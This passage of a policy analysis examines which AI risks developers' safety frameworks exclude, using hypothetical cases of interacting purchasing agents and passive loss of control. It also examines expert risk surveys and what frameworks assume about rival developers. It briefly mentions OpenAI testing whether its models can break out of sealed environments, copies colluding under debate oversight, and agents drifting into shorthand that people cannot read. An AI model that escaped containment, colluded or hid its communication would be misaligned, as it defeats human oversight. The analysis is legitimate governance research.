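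Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation moves from one tier to another through its own deployment decisions, even if its agents become no more capable. In frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, a model's capabilities trigger the safeguards. A developer could test a purchasing agent thoroughly before release and still not know which tier its customers' use of it would fall into. This supports the argument that someone other than the developer has to oversee the setting in which agents are deployed.

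### Case B has no natural owner

Each manufacturer in Case B had contracts with its suppliers, but the forty manufacturers had no agreement with each other. Reid and colleagues define a tier by the least authority that two interacting agents share, so the manufacturers were in an open environment. They never exchanged messages and affected each other only through prices and stocks.

Two of the risk factors in the report describe this almost exactly. One is a shared environment that links agents even if they ignore each other. The other is a common signal, such as a rising price, that leads many agents to make the same decision at the same moment. To address the resulting instability, the report proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, as well as market-wide monitoring and circuit breakers, which Tomašev and colleagues also propose. These remedies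 need somebody to run the market. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers because an exchange operator and a regulator can impose them, but there is no operator or regulator to do this for industrial solvents sold under hundreds of private contracts.

A marketplace would bind buyers and sellers to its rules and settle their disputes, but it would not necessarily help the hospitals. The patients who needed dialysis were not party to any of these contracts, and an operator that earned a fee on each trade might even lose money by halting the rush. A government could require the operator to put medical supplies first. This is probably the clearest case in which another institution is better placed than a developer to act.

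Each of the three developers in Case B would know which manufacturers used its model, an advantage no other institution in the case has. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation usually cannot see which models its partners' agents run on unless a shared agreement makes them disclose it, so it cannot tell how many of them have the same weaknesses. Each developer could work out roughly how many agents would react to a price rise in the same way, and could warn its customers or a regulator. A division of labour that left the developers out entirely would waste this information.

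### Problems that nobody has taken on

Reid and colleagues list several problems that lie beyond any single organisation. For some of them, the technical parts already exist and nobody has put them together:

- **Identity.** Agents need credentials that strangers can check. The technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, solved a similar problem for secure websites. Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government money, and report that none has taken on the job.
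- **Reputation.** Agents could rate each other, but one owner can create many agents that praise one another, and language models that summarise gossip tend to give praise too much weight. No reputation system in use deals with both problems.
- **Emergency stops.** If a failure spreads through several platforms, no operator can stop it alone. No standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what would protect an operator from being sued for halting everyone's business.
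- **Early warning.** Somebody would have to watch a whole population of agents to notice a small group gaining unusual abilities or influence. No one has the vantage point to do this across open networks.
- **Readable messages.** Agents may drift towards shorthand that people cannot follow. In an open network, nobody is responsible for keeping their messages legible.
- **Shared records of failures.** Public databases mostly collect incidents that have already caused visible harm. Companies keep their smaller failures to themselves, although these may be the most useful for prevention.

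Companies have an interest in solving some of these problems. A shop wants to know whether a visitor is a real customer's agent, so identity checks could spread through ordinary commerce. OpenAI already has its ChatGPT agent sign its requests so that websites can confirm where they came from. But people can also run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue a credential. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. A perfect identity system would not have prevented the shortage in Case B, because all forty agents were genuine, but it would have made it easier to find out afterwards who had ordered what.

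An emergency stop would have helped directly, but it has the weakest commercial case because each operator would bear the cost and legal risk of a halt while most of the benefit would go to others. Reid and colleagues expect such infrastructure to be much cheaper to build before large numbers of agents depend on open networks.

Their list calls for some caution because they chose the risks selectively. They also acknowledge that agents have not yet been seen taking over or rewriting shared infrastructure at scale, so some of the gaps may matter less than they appear to. The report identifies missing institutions in more detail than anyone else has, but it does not create any or make policy recommendations, and under its disclaimer, publication does not commit the Australian government to any action.

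### Slower harms have fewer takers

Reid and colleagues exclude the kind of harm in Case A, in which a country's firms and ministries hand over their decisions to obedient AI systems. They describe it much as Kulveit and colleagues do, and add that companies' risk departments hardly register losses of dignity and control. Reid and colleagues leave this harm to the AI safety community and to "other disciplines entirely". Google DeepMind also described the problem well but left it to others.

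The UK government funds research on related risks. In 2024 it announced up to £8.5 million for a programme on "systemic" AI safety, run by what is now the AI Security Institute, with first grants of up to £200,000 each. The programme covers the society and infrastructure around AI systems, including the risk that a system fails in finance or health care. A funded project could study a bank that can no longer set lending policy without its software. But the announced subjects, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, mostly involve something going wrong, whereas nothing visibly goes wrong in Case A.

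European law goes further than research grants. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to let a person ignore or reverse their decisions and stop them, and it expects the people overseeing them to be alert to their own tendency to rely on the machine. High-risk uses include assessing whether a person should get a loan. If the country in Case A were in the EU, a regulator could check that the bank's staff had the power and training to overrule the software. But the regulator would examine one system at a time and might find each bank's arrangements satisfactory, and no one would be responsible for noticing that nobody in the industry had overruled a system for years.

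The companies themselves hold some of the best evidence. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its models for work and has developed a measure of AI's effect on the labour market. In February 2026 it also reported how people supervise its agents. Experienced users let the agents act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. The agents stopped to ask questions more often as tasks became more complex. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people were changing how they supervised the agents rather than giving up. However, the findings come from users who had chosen a new tool, and may not hold for an institution such as a finance ministry that has used automation for over a decade.

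OpenAI has asked the public for ideas on industrial policy and said it would fund some researchers. Such grants give the company influence over what researchers study, and a company that profits from automation may not want to pay for research that recommends less of it. An independent statistics office could avoid that conflict by asking firms how many important decisions they had delegated to AI, as it already asks about wages and output, but a government would have to tell it to do so.

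Governments already have ministries, taxes and official statistics for dealing with unemployment and inequality. They may respond too slowly or choose badly, but somebody is clearly responsible. No institution has the same clear responsibility for passive loss of control, which concerns how governments themselves make decisions. A finance ministry, for example, is unlikely to investigate whether it has stopped exercising its own judgment, but a parliament, a court of auditors or a similar outside body could.

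### Whom the experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how serious 24 kinds of AI risk were and who should deal with them. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered the years to 2030. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale.

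The experts rated some excluded risks about as highly as the risks that developers' frameworks cover. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers or states each scored 3.49, and the concentration of power scored 3.47. The experts estimated that if organisations took no further measures, the chance of a catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent from dangerous capabilities, 18 per cent from concentrated power and 16.6 per cent from competition. The margins of error on these figures overlap.

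With practical and affordable measures, the estimates fell to 7 per cent for competition and 11 per cent for concentrated power, while the estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11 per cent. The experts may have thought competition was easier to restrain than the other two, although Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot distinguish this from other explanations.

Multi-agent risk was not among the five risks with the highest severity scores. After practical measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent and five stayed above 10 per cent. Multi-agent risk was not one of those five, so the experts' estimate for it under that scenario must lie between 5 and 10 per cent. This is lower than the 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but hardly low enough to justify ignoring it.

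These percentages are opinions with no record of accuracy as forecasts. People who agree to join such a panel may worry about AI more than most specialists do. Saeri and colleagues concede that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad, since they put a million deaths and a permanent slide into authoritarian rule at the same level. The period to 2030 also captures fast harms better than slow ones. In Case A, the bank could still reverse course after five years, so an expert asked about that period might reasonably give the case a low score.

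For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave similar scores to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Ordinary users and the people affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The hospitals in Case B are in much the same position, since they could be badly hurt and could do very little to prevent it.

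This counts against the idea that a developer can leave out a risk because governments are better placed to handle it. It does not refute the idea, because the scores combined three things: whether an actor ought to deal with a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and whether it helps to cause the harm. An expert could have given developers a 5 for the concentration of power because they cause it, while doubting that they could fix it. Google DeepMind's argument is mostly about ability, which the study did not measure separately.

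Saeri and colleagues would not rely on developers alone, because a careful developer bears the cost of slowing down while everybody shares the benefit. They want governments to change those incentives, for instance through liability or compulsory insurance. The same reasoning applies to a marketplace deciding whether to halt trading and to a bank deciding whether to keep its lending staff.

### Who has taken up what

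Google DeepMind's claim about who is better placed to handle these risks holds up fairly well on authority. No developer can make its rivals' agents wait before they cancel a contract, and none should decide how a ministry governs. But most of the bodies with money for multi-agent research have no authority over companies, and the governments that do have authority have not yet told anyone to use it on either hypothetical case. In the table, "no taker found" marks a gap in mandate, money or power.

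| Excluded risk | Mandate | Money | Published work | Power to change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm between agents whose owners share rules | Whoever runs the shared rules, for its own members | Joint fund of up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA | Reid and colleagues; guidance from Singapore and from cybersecurity agencies; US guidance planned | Marketplaces and platforms, over their own members |
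| Harm between agents with no common rules, as in Case B | No taker found | The same joint fund | Reid and colleagues; Tomašev and colleagues | The EU over each developer's models; no taker found for a halt across platforms |
| Credentials that any agent can check | No taker found | No taker found for a universal issuer | Mature technical standards | Payment networks and platforms, over those who use them |
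| Unemployment and inequality | Governments, through general economic policy | Public budgets; research grants planned by OpenAI | Anthropic's labour-market data; OpenAI's policy ideas; Saeri and colleagues | Parliaments and tax authorities |
| Passive loss of control, as in Case A | No taker found | No dedicated fund found; the UK's systemic safety grants come closest | Kulveit and colleagues; Anthropic's data on how people supervise agents | The EU over single high-risk systems; no taker found for the overall trend |

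## What the boundaries assume about the number of developers and AI systems

A developer might leave out harm between AI systems because it expects one company or one AI system to end up with decisive power, rather than because someone else is better placed to deal with that harm. It would then see little point in studying how rival systems treat each other. Most of the documents do not directly address whether power will be concentrated in this way, but they contain some evidence of what developers assume. The evidence differs for the number of developers, the number of owners whose systems interact, and the number of copies of a model that run at once.

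### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues build Google DeepMind's agenda on five assumptions about how AGI will develop:

- developers will keep relying on roughly today's methods, which combine learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data;
- AI systems will not stop improving once they match the most capable people;
- nobody can say with confidence when very capable systems will arrive;
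- AI that automates research could speed up its own development;
- capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

Shah and colleagues explain what each of their five assumptions means for their safety work. None of the assumptions concerns how many developers will reach AGI or whether one will get there far ahead of the others.

Some of the assumptions still bear on how many developers there will be. If progress keeps depending on enormous computing power, probably only a few companies will be able to afford it, although more efficient algorithms could help smaller developers catch up. The assumption that AI progress will not come in sudden jumps implies that one developer is less likely to leap ahead overnight. However, Shah and colleagues define a jump relative to the resources developers put in, and they set no limit on how much progress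 can happen in a year. One developer could therefore pull far ahead without contradicting the assumption, particularly if AI speeds up AI research.

Suppose two developers are three months apart, and the leader starts to improve its models five times as fast as before, the pace at which OpenAI's framework would treat self-improvement as Critical. If the follower keeps to the old pace, then after three months the leader will be ahead by what used to be fifteen months of progress. If the follower then speeds up in the same way, it will still be three months behind on the calendar, but five times as far behind in capability as at the start. Whether that gives the leader decisive power would depend on what it could do in those three months.

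The agenda's approach to misuse does rely on an assumption about who builds AI, but not about how many developers there will be. A developer can keep a dangerous capability from criminals only if it controls access to that capability, so Shah and colleagues assume that such capabilities will appear in "frontier AI models produced by centralized development". This assumption would still hold if ten companies each developed a model centrally.

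Shah and colleagues also describe how the assumption could fail. A dangerous capability might come from several components working together, each easy to reproduce even though the whole system is not. Suppose a system for cyberattacks combines a search tool, a code writer and a coordinator, and the code writer's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker could build a code writer that doesn't refuse and connect it to the other components. This scenario resembles the "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues described eight months later, but Shah and colleagues raised it only as a way for bad actors to get around safeguards.

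Elsewhere they assume that there are several developers. They warn about races, and they write that "all frontier developers" need to adopt safeguards for the risk of misuse to fall much. Their examples of structural risk include both a unipolar and a multipolar future. In one, everybody relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, which fixes society's values. In the other, AI makes it easier to attack without being identified, which upsets the balance between rival powers. They probably thought both futures were possible, since they listed both.

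### Clauses written with rivals in mind

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and written their competitors into their safety rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what other companies' models already make possible. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, criminals could use that model, and OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

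Fortune (2025) reported this rule more broadly, writing that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's wording also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI still do better than the rival.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' dangerous models when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. In both places, OpenAI treats a rival's model as a substitute for its own. This makes sense for weapons, because a novice who wants help needs only one model and will look for the least protected, but it makes much less sense for agents that interact. A purchasing agent that cancels contracts within the hour does little damage alone, but it can do a lot when rivals' agents behave the same way, as in Case B. Careless competitors can therefore make a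 developer's own safeguards more important, and OpenAI's rule does not account for this.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the version that took effect in July. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

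This condition makes one of Anthropic's most important commitments depend on polarity. The commitment to pause can apply if Anthropic is well ahead, but if several companies are level, Anthropic may continue, and so may the others if they reason in the same way. The commitment is therefore weakest when the companies are under the most competitive pressure. The condition would be unnecessary if Anthropic were sure of staying far ahead.

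Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

The condition limits only what Anthropic has promised, so the company can still slow down by choice. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic said its six-week delay in training new frontier models was unrelated to any safety incident. The report does not show whether Anthropic thought it had a significant lead at the time.

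OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an older promise about competitors, which OpenAI summarized in 2023 as helping them with safety "instead of racing with them in late-stage AGI development". The promise assumes that OpenAI will still have competitors at that stage. The two newer provisions let a company respond to its rivals and keep competing, but if OpenAI kept the Charter promise, it would stop racing, leaving fewer competing projects as AGI came close.

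OpenAI seems to have prepared in 2023 for its own dominance as well as for strong rivals. It had a cap on its shareholders' returns, which only a company that thought it might win on an enormous scale would need.

OpenAI has since taken an explicit position on polarity in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they want many companies to succeed, not a race with a "sole winner". They argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They also complained that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and proposed shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

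Although the proposal is about many companies, its tests apply to one model at a time. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set these thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. For the first threshold, the developer's evidence would focus on how well people can monitor the model. InfoCom reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged two weaknesses of perplexity: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model behaves towards another company's models. Even if ten companies passed every threshold with models that people can monitor very well, their customers could still cause a shortage like the one in Case B.

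### Many owners, seen one at a time

Developers expect many people and organisations to run AI systems. In describing the benefits of AGI, Shah and colleagues expect agents to become widely accessible, so that individuals and small organisations can tackle problems that only large institutions could before. In 2023, OpenAI expected wide access to its models to lead to "decentralized power". Neither describes a world in which one owner controls all the important systems.

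In the safety plans, however, an owner appears mainly as a possible criminal. For example, one argument OpenAI suggests for a release being safe is that the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm. Staff can check this customer by customer, and each of the forty manufacturers in Case B would pass. The number of customers, and whether they were competing for the same solvent, would not change the conclusion.

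This makes the number of owners the most neglected of the three counts. Developers know roughly how many customers they have and welcome more, but they have not said how that growth should change their assessment of a model, except when some of the new customers are dangerous.

### When copies count as one system

When they discuss alignment, Shah and colleagues in effect treat all copies of a model as one system, because they hold that examining the model is enough however many copies are running. They write that a larger deployment is riskier because people would find it harder to oversee so much activity, but they do not mention that the copies might affect each other.

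When they discuss oversight, they treat copies as separate parties. In one method, two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. This works only if each copy has a reason to expose the other, which is why collusion worries them. OpenAI also treats its agents as separate parties when it tests containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI setting teams of its strongest models to break out of their sealed environments, or to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. The Hugging Face attack had shown why this matters, since OpenAI had intended each of those agents to work alone.

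The number of running copies plays a small role in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers train it further or releasing its weights. Its examples don't include growth from a thousand running copies to ten million, although OpenAI could decide that such growth counts. Scale does matter in at least one rule, which requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. That rule covers copies working inside OpenAI, where the company could change or stop all of them.

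Counting copies as one system also depends on the copies staying alike. If models could learn a lot while in use, copies with different owners might diverge. Shah and colleagues left this kind of change, which they call goal drift, to future work. If copies diverged, a developer could still replace them all with a retrained model, but it could no longer learn how they all behave by examining one.

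### Three explanations for the exclusions

The exclusions might come from a belief that one actor or system will dominate, from a division of labour with other institutions, or from developers being able to test only their own models. We would expect the documents to differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | What the documents should contain | What fits | What does not fit |
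|---|---|---|---|
| One actor or system will dominate | No rules about rivals; plans for a developer that is far ahead | OpenAI's cap on returns; warnings about one system or regime taking power | OpenAI's marginal-risk rule; Anthropic's lead condition; warnings about races |
| Division of labour | Named exclusions, with reasons and somebody else to do the work | Google DeepMind's stated exclusion; OpenAI leaving disruption to "societies" | Frameworks that never mention the excluded risks; misuse stays in, although it also needs outside help |
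| A developer can test only its own model | Risks that tests of one model can reveal, and no others | OpenAI's criterion of measurability; weapons risks in all the frameworks | No category for groups of the developer's own agents, which it can test |

The belief that one actor will dominate explains the documents worst. It conflicts with their rules about rivals and with one of Google DeepMind's main reasons for leaving structural risks out, that a developer is badly placed to act on them. This reason depends largely on there being other developers. If Google were the only supplier of lending software in Case A, it could refuse to sell and the banks would have nowhere else to go, although using that power over a country would raise serious questions. In Case B, a sole supplier could retrain all forty purchasing agents. A developer that expected to dominate would therefore expect to have more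 power to prevent both harms, and would have less reason to leave them to others.

A weaker version of this explanation, in which a company expects several rivals for now and a single winner later, is harder to rule out. The Charter promise about "late-stage" development is consistent with this, as is the possibility that AI research will speed itself up. Some dangers that developers describe also involve a single actor taking power. Shah and colleagues worry most about a powerful AI system that deliberately disempowers people, and OpenAI warned in 2023 about an autocratic government with a decisive lead. But the companies want to prevent these outcomes, and they could fear them while thinking them unlikely.

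Division of labour better explains the documents that openly state what they leave out. Google DeepMind names structural risks, gives reasons for excluding them and calls for better governance, and it has since helped to pay for outside research on interacting agents. But developers also include some risks that they cannot handle alone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safe AGI "cannot be achieved by any single organization", and it applied this to safety as a whole, including misuse. The need for outside help therefore cannot be what separates the excluded risks from the included ones. Division of labour also fails to explain frameworks that omit structural risks without comment, because others cannot take over work if they don't know it has been left to them.

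The limits of testing best explain the safety frameworks' boundaries. The frameworks depend on tests that a company can run on its own computers, and measurability was the only one of OpenAI's criteria that both hypothetical cases failed. Even the marginal-risk rule reflects these limits, because OpenAI cannot inspect a rival's safeguards directly and has to rely largely on public evidence.

Developers can also test models other than their own. They can buy access to each other's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluated each other's. Shah and colleagues describe another option in discussing the benefits of AGI. They recommend studying markets and the spread of misinformation with Concordia, a simulation tool that lets researchers fill an artificial society with AI agents, run it many times with different settings and watch how the agents behave. The same method could test forty purchasing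 agents during a plant closure, although the result would depend on how well the simulation matched a real market.

Neither of the two better explanations accounts for the omission of groups of agents that run on a developer's own model. Nobody else has the same access to these groups, so the developer cannot reasonably leave them to others, and it can test them at any time. Anthropic tested such groups in 2026 but did not give the subject a category in its framework. The most likely reason for the omission is that methods have lagged behind. Most early safety research dealt with one person relying on one system, and developers built their early tests around a single model. Anthropic's researchers also said in 2025 that they lacked the capacity for much of the list that included multi-agent alignment, which suggests they were short of time rather than convinced that the subject would never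 matter.

### What an omission can and cannot show

A rule about rivals shows only that the developer thought rivals were possible. Anthropic could believe it will probably pull ahead and still want a condition for the case in which it does not. Similarly, Altman and Brockman described the kind of industry they favor, which may not be the kind they expect. A company that wants to reassure governments and the public has reason to say that it does not seek to be the only winner, whatever it expects privately.

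Silence about polarity is even harder to interpret, because many people with different views and purposes write these documents. An engineer may leave polarity out of a framework because it would not change any test, or a lawyer may do so because the law does not require it. Even explicit commitments can leave readers unsure. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers debated whether an earlier description of if-then commitments meant that a company would pause even if its competitors did not. One conceded that the text was not explicit, but thought it would be odd to promise a delay and silently exempt cases in which competitors continued.

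The number of companies is also weak evidence of who holds decisive power. Altman and Brockman note that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, for security and competitiveness. If one government took control of five developers, they would still count as five companies under the marginal-risk rule and the lead condition, but the world might be unipolar.

The companies could settle much of this by writing down what they expect. Google DeepMind could add its expectation to its agenda as a sixth assumption, for example that models from several developers will work for owners with conflicting interests, and explain what this means for its safety work, as it does for the other five. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version could treat rivals' agents as systems that OpenAI's own agents will meet, as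 well as alternatives that a criminal might choose.
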